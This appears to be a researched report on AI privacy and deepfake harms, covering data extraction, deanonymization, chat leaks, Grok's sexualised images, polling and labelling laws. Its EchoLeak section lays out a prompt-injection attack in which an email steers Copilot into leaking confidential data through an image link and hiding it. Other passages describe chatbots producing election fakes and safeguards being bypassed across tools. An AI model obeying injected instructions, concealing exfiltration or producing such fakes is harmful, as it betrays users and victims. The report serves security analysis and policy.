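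In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some included people's names and contact details. In 2023, many of the same researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training text for about $200.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent test on GPT-J-6B, a small open-weight model. The researchers sent it 5,000 nearly empty prompts, and its replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data. The test exposed no secrets, because the addresses came from emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron that American authorities published in 2003. GPT-J-6B dates from 2021, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a similar test would extract addresses from a current assistant.

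According to the paper, such leaks are easy to overcount. If a prompt ends with "please send an email to", the model almost always adds something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they could find in the training data. An attacker usually has no copy of that data, so would struggle to tell a real person's details from invented ones.

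For users of AI features, memorisation is a risk mainly if the provider trains on what they write. Models can also reproduce public posts, but these are much easier to find with a search engine while they are still online. The danger is greatest for text that someone has since deleted or never meant to publish.

### Identifying people from what they write

A model can also expose people without having memorised anything about them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer traits such as age, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a right turn from the left-hand lane, and the model guesses Melbourne, which is known for them.

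Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI could work out people's names from their traits. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and mostly gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

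Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify, and nine of those names seemed to be right, although the researchers could not fully confirm them. Results were much worse when people revealed less about themselves. In a separate test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' accounts across film communities. When they required 99% of the matches to be correct, they found only 2.8% of the pairs.

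Outside the laboratory, a larger share of the names the agent gives could also be wrong. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same for ordinary accounts, even if the rate of correct ones falls. The agent named the wrong person in about 7% of the Hacker News cases. If that rate held and the agent correctly identified only 10% of ordinary accounts, roughly four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong. A stalker or an authoritarian government might still act on them.

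Photos can also reveal where people have been. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that people were using OpenAI's o3 model to work out where pictures were taken, based on details such as buildings and menus, though the model was sometimes wrong.

Identifying people from their online activity doesn't strictly require AI. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from hers. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab's group that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator but make the search far cheaper. At up to $4 per attempt, trying 10,000 accounts would cost at most $40,000. Refusing to use AI features doesn't protect against this, because the attacker needs only the victim's public posts.

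### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injection, by contrast, does require the victim to have an AI feature. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for businesses that can read an employee's emails and files. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attack would work:

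1. An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal business request so that Microsoft's filter does not recognise them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot gathers material for its answer, including internal files and the attacker's email.
3. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot adds an image to its answer and puts confidential information into the image's web address.
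4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of an AI product in commercial use, though researchers did this in a test.

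Microsoft's statement is partly reassuring because the company can search its own records, which outsiders can't. But customers were unlikely to notice and report a theft, since a victim would have seen at most a broken image, and the email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

Part of the problem was ordinary web security, since the program loaded images automatically and the attack went through a Microsoft service that the program trusted. But the attack would not have worked without AI, because an email can't search a company's files by itself. The attacker would have had to steal a password or persuade the employee to install malicious software.

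The repair blocked one route of attack but left the underlying weakness. A language model receives the user's question, the company's files and a stranger's email as text, and any of that text can act as an instruction. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside messages separate from internal documents and limiting what the assistant can reach. Both measures make the assistant less useful, because it may ignore a customer's email that the employee needs.

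### Chats that users published by mistake

The best-known leaks of chatbot conversations involved no attacker. In April 2025, Meta launched an app for its Meta AI chatbot with a public feed called Discover. By June, journalists had found chats there that users almost certainly did not mean to publish, including questions about tax evasion and legal trouble. Some contained names or home addresses. Meta said that chats stayed private unless users chose to post them through a multi-step process, but nobody knows how many users misunderstood that process.

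ChatGPT had a similar problem. Users could create a link to a conversation, usually to share with someone, and tick a box that let search engines find it. In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google. OpenAI quickly removed the option and worked to get the pages out of search results, but 404 Media later reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 conversations.

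In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users pressed the share button, Grok created a public page that search engines could find, although the users had not ticked any box about search engines. Some of the chats were about medical or psychological problems, and at least one contained a password.

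The design of the sharing tools caused all three leaks. The same thing can happen without AI. In 2020, invitation links to private WhatsApp groups appeared in Google search results in much the same way. AI made the leaks more revealing because people tell chatbots things they would never post online. Still, the totals count conversations rather than victims, and many people presumably shared a joke or some code on purpose.

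Ordinary security failures can expose far more. In early 2026, a security researcher told 404 Media that the app Chat & Ask AI had left its database open. The researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The company had misconfigured the database, a mistake that has also exposed users of many apps without AI. There was no public evidence that criminals had copied the messages.

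### Sexual images of real people on X

In the Grok scandal of early 2026, users had Grok turn photos, often already public, into sexual images. This harmed people without revealing any secrets.

X users had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit pictures since spring 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). An update in July made Grok better at preserving the face in the original photo. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures posted by others. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women and children. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

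In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

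The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that also covered men and children. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found that about 65% were sexualised, which implies a total of just over three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true number could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000 through chance alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000", but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum.

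Neither total is a count of real people undressed without consent. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, and some users may have edited photos of themselves or made pictures of invented people. The scale was still unusually large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

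X limited image creation by @Grok to paying users on January 8. About a week later, it said nobody could use the account to put real people in bikinis or similar clothing. These changes greatly reduced the share of the public account's images that showed people in minimal attire. The research group AI Forensics had found such people in 53% of the images it collected around the turn of the year (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). By mid-January, the share had fallen to nearly 10%, according to the Canadian commissioner's report.

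The restrictions did not initially cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make such images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters found Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when users said those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the platform.

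### What regulators found about Grok

On June 11, 2026, the Canadian commissioner published his findings that X and xAI had used people's personal information without valid consent, for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies replied that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. He rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

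His report treats a deepfake as personal information about the person it shows, even though the content is false. A sexual deepfake can therefore violate someone's privacy even if every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling it as AI-generated would not undo the harm.

The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that new safeguards had halved the number of sexualised deepfakes, which he considered far too little. Bryant reports in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* that the company refused to suspend the tool until its safeguards were adequate and that Dufresne had no power to force it. It is unclear how anyone measured the reduction. X told his office that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI said it could not reliably count harmful images made in its own app.

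Other authorities have been slower. Britain's ICO (2026) and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened data protection inquiries in February. Ofcom, the British media regulator, began its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) in January and had not decided by October whether X had broken the law. The investigation doesn't cover xAI because British online safety law limits what Ofcom can investigate about standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026).

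The European Commission was also still investigating in early December. Vergnolle points out that EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but that X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users. These are allegations, but how quickly the January restrictions worked suggests that X could have prevented much of the flood.

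The surge in fake nudes was due partly to AI and partly to Grok's design. People could make fake nudes with photo editing long before Grok, but not millions of them in nine days. Yet Grok had been able to edit photos for months without producing fake nudes on this scale. The new button, Musk's promotion and the public posting of Grok's results probably mattered as much as the quality of the model. Refusing to use Grok would not have protected the victims, because other people gave it their photos.

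### Why a lack of known victims proves little

Researchers have shown that attackers could use AI features to steal private data, but there is no public record of anyone stealing data from millions of people this way. The lack of a record is less reassuring if victims would not notice the theft.

If criminals used prompt injection to steal data from ten companies, and each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 60% chance that all ten stayed secret. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, that chance would be only 0.1%. EchoLeak was probably closer to the first case, because it left the victim little to notice. Someone whose anonymous account an AI agent has identified may also never find out, or may find out only when a stranger comes to their home.

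Outsiders could estimate the number of Grok images within weeks because @Grok posted them in public, but nobody has a comparable estimate for the private Grok app. If all the images had come from the app, the public might have known only about isolated complaints.

Criminals may also have had little reason to use these methods so far. Stolen passwords and fake invoices still work, and many companies have only recently given assistants access to their files. Attacks could become more common as more people connect an assistant to their mail, even if the assistants become no easier to attack.

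The lack of reports is some evidence against theft on a very large scale. If criminals had used AI assistants to steal email from millions of mailboxes, banks and police would probably have noticed a wave of fraud and blackmail. But they might not have noticed a few hundred thefts of company documents, particularly if the thieves used the information quietly.

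## Surveys and user behaviour

Researchers know of few data thefts through AI features, but most Americans expect AI to make their data less safe, and many of them use it anyway.

### What people expect to happen to their data

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). When asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI)" would make people's personal information more or less secure, 71% said less secure, 3% said more secure, 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure.

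The survey question didn't specify a threat, so some people may have pictured Gemini reading their mail and others a criminal using a cloned voice. The 71% figure is good evidence that people fear for their data, but it doesn't measure how many object to any one feature.

An Ipsos poll from early 2026 was a little more relevant to AI features. According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of American adults agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". But people can be nervous about a product because it makes mistakes or threatens their job, so this figure doesn't measure privacy concerns separately either.

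### Fear for privacy and lack of interest

Pew did separate the two motives for chatbots. It asked the 2,502 people who did not use one how much each of five reasons mattered:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not interested in using them" | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| "I'm concerned about how my personal information will be used" | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| "I don't trust them to give accurate information" | 45% | 30% | 23% |
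| "I don't know how to use them" | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| "I think others will judge me for using them" | 3% | 11% | 85% |

The two percentages add up to 114%, so at least 14% of non-users must have given both lack of interest and privacy as major reasons. At most 40% of non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, cited privacy as a major reason without also citing lack of interest. Better privacy protection alone would therefore probably win over fewer people than the 54% of non-users who cited privacy.

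The balance may be different for AI features in everyday software, which are harder to avoid than a chatbot. Someone with no interest in inbox summaries may have to find a setting to turn them off. This can annoy people who were previously indifferent, and a poll might record their annoyance as opposition to AI.

To find out whether people object to a feature itself or to the loss of privacy, a pollster could ask whether they would want it if it ran entirely on their own device and nobody else could see the data.

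### How many people worry about misinformation

Full Fact (2026) commissioned a YouGov poll of British adults at the end of March 2026. Of those surveyed, 80% were concerned about political misinformation and 66% thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated political misinformation. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated.

The 80% covers all political misinformation, including ordinary lies, so it doesn't measure how much of the worry is about AI. The 3% includes only people who chose "very easy", and others may have found the task fairly easy. Still, people are right not to be very confident, since the volunteers in the DF26 experiment missed nearly half the fakes.

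Concern looks much lower when a question offers a neutral answer. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 American adults in July and August, asked whether AI would make it easier or harder to know what information about the government is true. 34% said harder, 22% said easier and 43% said neither. 35% said AI would make it harder to correct false information before it spreads widely, while 23% said easier.

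The British and American polls cover different countries and subjects, so wording can't explain the whole gap between 80% and 34%. But people can easily agree that they are concerned about something bad. Answering which way AI will push things requires a prediction, and many people evidently don't expect much change.

A newer AP-NORC poll, often cited in arguments about AI, provides little evidence about misinformation or privacy because its published results include no question on either. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults said in late September that AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so many of the 64% may have been thinking of jobs or loss of control.

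### People who follow AI news worry more

Yan and colleagues studied public concern about the 2024 US presidential election. They found that four in five respondents had some worry about AI's role in election misinformation, and that those who consumed more news about AI tended to worry more (reported in Simon and Altay, 2025, *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*).

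Simon and Altay suspect that alarming coverage creates some of this worry. That is plausible, because most voters can't count fakes themselves and have to rely on what they read. But people who already worry about AI may also choose to read more about it, and people who follow politics closely may both worry more and read more. Even if the news did cause the worry, some of the coverage may have been accurate and left its readers better informed.

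Researchers could test the effect of coverage by giving randomly chosen people more news about AI and then measuring their concern. The Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz did something similar, and its effect on concern seems to have faded.

Worry about fakes might itself do damage. Simon and Altay describe the third-person effect, in which people think others are more easily influenced than they are. A voter who has never believed a fake may doubt an election result because he assumes his neighbours were fooled.

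The British poll gives some support to this concern. Of the 80% who were worried about political misinformation, 42% (about 34% of all adults) said it had affected their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected how likely they were to vote. But people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour, so the second figure doesn't show that a fifth of the electorate became less likely to vote.

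### Use has grown along with concern

More than a billion people use AI. In Pew's February survey, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Among all adults, 24% used chatbots to create or edit images or videos, so many people use the kind of technology that critics associate with fakes.

Over the same period, Americans have become warier of AI. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

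Many people who worry about AI and privacy must also use AI. If 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% use chatbots, at least 20% of adults belong to both groups, which is at least two in five chatbot users. The true share is probably higher.

Even heavy users of AI are more often pessimistic than optimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026. Among heavy users, 34% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 23% a positive one. Non-users were more pessimistic, at 46% and 11%. The difference may exist because using AI reassures people, or because people who like AI use it more.

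A similar split appears outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and Britain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, but only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. These answers are compatible because someone can ask a chatbot about a news story and still want a journalist to have checked the facts.

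### Why worried people keep using AI

People can use AI and still be sincerely worried about it. Someone who fears that fakes will damage elections would lose a useful tool by giving up ChatGPT and gain almost no protection, because other people would go on making fakes.

People seem to distinguish between harm to society and harm to themselves. In AP-NORC's summer poll, 52% said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it over the next ten years, but only 26% said the same about themselves.

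In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Users notice the time they save right away, while a data leak might happen later or not at all. Some people therefore accept a privacy risk they dislike, and others may underestimate it because nothing bad has happened to them yet.

Defaults matter even more for AI features, because people can use them without deciding to. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who used chatbots. Another 10% were not sure whether they had read one. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the Reuters Institute's researchers use the term "incidental AI exposure" for encountering AI in services people use for other purposes. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026)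 reports that a fifth of respondents in the nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week.

Avoiding AI completely can be difficult. Someone who leaves Gmail has to give a new address to their bank, their doctor and everyone they know. Employees may have no choice about the software they use at work, where 38% of employed Americans use chatbots. The young women who build their own computers to keep AI off them show that avoiding it is possible but can take a lot of effort.

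### What an opt-out rate would show

Good figures on how many people turn AI features off are hard to find. Pew asked people whether they read AI search summaries but did not report whether they had tried to get rid of them. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. This measures how many people avoid AI, or think they do, but not how many have switched off a particular feature.

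Companies could provide much better evidence because they can often see which accounts have a feature turned on. But even a published opt-out rate would be easy to misread. Suppose that 30% of an email service's users don't want AI to read their mail. If 40% of those people know that a setting exists, and half of them take the trouble to change it, only 6% of all users will opt out:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06

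The company could then report that 94% of its users had kept the feature, although nearly a third of them did not want it. (All these numbers are invented.)

Low use of an opt-in feature doesn't prove that people dislike it, because some who would find it useful never hear about it or never get round to turning it on. The best test would ask randomly chosen users a clear yes-or-no question about the feature, with neither answer preselected.

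### Why online votes prove little

Open votes on websites can give a very distorted picture of what users want, since the people with the strongest feelings are the most likely to take part. For example, a browser company might ask its million users whether they want AI features. If 10% strongly object and 30% of those people vote, they will cast 30,000 votes against. If the other 90% want the features but only 2% of them vote, they will cast 18,000 votes in favour. About 63% of the votes will then be against the features, although only 10% of users oppose them.

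AP-NORC's poll of 1,036 people is better evidence than the website's vote with 48,000, because the pollsters chose people from a panel designed to represent American households. The website's voters were self-selected and may have followed a link from a forum where everyone already agreed, so more votes would not fix the problem.

Professional polls have a milder version of the same problem. Pew's February survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later left it. Pollsters adjust their results to match the population's age, education and other traits, but they can't fully adjust for attitudes they haven't measured. People who guard their privacy most carefully may be less willing to answer a long survey about their lives, so these polls may slightly understate worry about personal data.

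### What a poll can settle

A poll can show whether people have consented to a feature. A poll of Gmail users, for example, could ask whether they know its AI features are on, what they think the software reads, and whether they want it to read their mail. If many don't know the features are on, leaving the default setting unchanged doesn't amount to agreement, even if the features are perfectly safe. And if 60% of users are happy for AI to read their mail, their consent doesn't cover the other 40% or the people who write to Gmail users.

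A poll can't show whether a feature is dangerous, because respondents have no special knowledge of how it works. A survey of every Microsoft 365 Copilot user would not have revealed the EchoLeak flaw. The 71% who expect AI to make their data less secure could be right, but how many of them there are adds little to the evidence from security tests.

Trust in recordings is an exception, because one feared harm is that people will stop believing genuine video, and a poll can measure belief directly. AP-NORC asked people how likely they would be to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it. Only 29% said extremely or very likely, compared with 49% for information scientists had verified and 17% for information the media had verified.

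This figure is low if recordings are supposed to settle disputes, and it casts doubt on the hope that people will turn to journalists when they can't trust their eyes. However, "the media" includes outlets that a respondent despises as well as the ones they rely on. AP-NORC reported no earlier figure for photographs and video, so this poll can't show whether AI has lowered trust in them. Asking the same question every year would help show whether Rini's prediction is coming true.

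## Tests of labels, provenance data, laws and off switches

Opposing the spread of a whole technology is harder to justify if milder measures would contain the harm. For AI-generated media, these measures include labels, hidden marks that software can read, and laws against particular uses. For AI features, they include off switches, opt-in defaults and data protection law.

### Signed records attached to a file

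Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. An image generator that follows the standard works roughly like this:

1. It writes a record stating that an AI model made the image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the record.
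3. It signs the record with a secret key that a certificate links to the company.
4. Software that later opens the image recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the record is intact and belongs to this image.

Editing programs can add signed entries of their own, and some cameras sign the photos they take.

The signature on a provenance record is very hard to forge, but the record is easily lost. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many websites discard it when they compress an upload. The signature also doesn't cover what people say about a picture, so a genuine photo with a false caption can still carry a valid record. In 2025, Nikon had to revoke its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it had not taken.

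### Patterns hidden in the pixels

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the picture itself. Google trained two neural networks together, one to make pixel changes too faint to see and the other to recognise the pattern, even after cropping or compression. A screenshot can therefore keep the watermark while losing the C2PA record. But the watermark holds much less information than that record, and only people with access to the detector can read it.

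A determined forger may still be able to remove a SynthID watermark. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo built a tool, UnMarker, that reportedly removed 79% of the SynthID watermarks they tried it on, though Google disputed the figure.

Many companies now combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that images made with ChatGPT would carry SynthID watermarks, so two of the largest image generators now share a watermarking system.

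Neither method works well for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model also controls the program around it. Users of the original Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could remove its watermark by deleting a line of code. Developers can instead train a model to put a mark in every picture, which the first draft of an EU code of practice recommended, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. But users can retrain the model to weaken the mark, or choose a model without one. In DF26, the clips that viewers found hardest to spot came from an open-weight model, so watermarks may be least reliable for clips that people struggle to spot on their own.

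### Whether platforms show the marks

An embedded mark helps viewers only if a platform or other software detects it and tells them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A larger audit that autumn by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found labels on only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. These results fit Science Feedback's finding that 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label.

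The platforms could do better with existing technology, since the Post's file contained the provenance record when it reached them. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show such records and bar those platforms from knowingly removing them.

For now, a file can comply with a marking rule without helping the person who sees it. Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. In her example, someone receives a marked image from a friend in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark.

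Since August 2, 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required AI generators with more than a million monthly users to mark their output and offer a free detector. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS tested 13 companies with enough traffic for the law to apply. Seven seemed to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator.

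Detectors that read marks are much less likely than software that judges by appearance to call a genuine image AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) found that five popular detection tools made this mistake with about 13% of genuine images, and one did so with 40%. A genuine photo is very unlikely to contain a SynthID pattern by accident, so finding one is strong evidence of AI, though finding no mark is weak evidence either way.

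### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed (2026) describes both rounds in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed six chatbots to agree with false claims. All six kept refusing, but half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

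Safeguards on images were much weaker. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fake images, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots refused when the researchers asked them to write a hundred prompts for such images, but Grok wrote them.

This shows that people can get around every company's safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail. An earlier test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, reported that image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. That rate depends heavily on the prompts, so it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

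Some refusals were easy to undo. The slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, but the faster version removed the mark on request. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers gave it the picture. One company's safeguards therefore achieve little if a forger can edit the picture with another company's tool.

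The October results were mixed. ChatGPT now responded to the election fraud prompts with cartoons, but Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini's pictures no longer had a visible watermark. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Gemini's pictures still had an invisible watermark and that the other three companies' tools had changed little. The headline of Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, therefore fits two of the six companies better than the whole group.

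The researchers also gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated. Some said the picture showed a real event or credited it to a real photographer.

Much of this failure seems avoidable. After California's law took effect, Gemini was the only chatbot that read the information attached to the images. Its answers improved, and they also stated when that information was inconclusive. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most of the others did not check for labels. Teaching a chatbot to check for a label is much easier than teaching it to recognise a good fake from the image alone, though it won't help with fakes that have no label.

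### Fakes without a label

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed more than 5,000 people a mix of true and false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines found the other false headlines slightly more believable than a control group did.

Viewers who are less wary of clips without labels become easier to deceive when forgers remove the labels. Suppose a feed of 1,000 clips contains 100 AI-generated ones, 10 of which are meant to deceive. Labels appear on 60 of the 90 honest AI-generated clips but on none of the deceptive ones, because the forgers removed them. Only 40 of the 940 unlabelled clips are then AI-generated, or about 4%, compared with 10% of the whole feed, but those 40 include all 10 deceptive clips.

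Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as verified eliminated the effect and even slightly reversed it. This supports signing genuine footage as well as labelling fakes. Signing would also help with the liar's dividend, since a signed recording is harder to dismiss. However, a bystander with an old phone can't sign footage, and viewers may come to distrust unsigned footage from people who have no other proof.

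The experiments with warned viewers showed that even a perfect label reduces a fake's effect on belief without eliminating it, but that reduction is still worth having.

### Labelling duties in the European Union

Companies promised to mark AI-generated media before the law required it. Brennan Center (2025) assessed the pledges they made in an agreement for the 2024 elections, which included work on watermarks and signed provenance data. By August 2026, Lawrence Norden, a vice president at the Brennan Center, could no longer find the agreement's website and knew of no recent reports on how the companies were keeping it.

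Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turned similar promises into duties on August 2, 2026. It splits them between two groups:

- Companies that provide generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it.
- Organisations and professionals who use generators must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions.

The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fake places and events, so an invented flood counts even if it shows no recognisable person.

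An EU amending law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the labelling duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generators already on the market got until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub (2026).

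A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. IPTC (2026) reports that signatories agree to keep existing marks, where technically possible, when their systems transform someone else's file. If they do, Gemini should no longer turn a marked picture into an unmarked one.

The visible labelling duty has a large gap, because it doesn't cover people who use AI privately. RNZ (2025) describes a Filipino web developer who made a fake photo "for fun" with Google's image generator. The photo got more than a million views across social media, and he added the words "AI generated" only after seeing how widely people had shared it. A European who did the same for fun would have no duty to label the picture, though Google would have to put a hidden mark in it.

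It is too soon to tell how much the EU's rules have changed what people see, because the grace period ended only in early December. Indicator's test suggests that many companies were not ready in August.

### Sexual deepfakes

Labels do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, so lawmakers have banned the material. The US Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Justice Department prosecutes offenders. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

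The law relies on victims to find the images and complain, so it can shorten the time an image stays online but does not prevent someone from making it. The Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let victims sue the creators, but the House had not acted on it when Bloomberg Law published *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*, some time before August.

Critics, including EFF, fear that people will use the removal process against lawful speech. A platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete an image before investigating, because the law protects it if it removes a lawful image by mistake. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. He may have been joking, but a politician could try to use the process to remove an embarrassing picture. To see whether the law works, researchers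 would need to know how many requests platforms receive, how quickly they respond and how many lawful images they delete.

The EU has gone further and banned the tools. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that since December 2, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU adopted the ban within months of the public outcry over Grok. The ban is narrow, since companies can still offer image generators that don't produce this material.

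### Political deepfakes in American courts

Rules on political fakes have had more trouble in court, because American law strongly protects political speech. California passed two laws in September 2024. One banned distributing deceptive AI-generated election material near an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it.

Christopher Kohls had posted a parody advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and he sued. The first law allowed parody only with a disclaimer in large text, which would have filled the screen of his video. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that the first violated the constitutional right to free speech and that the second conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

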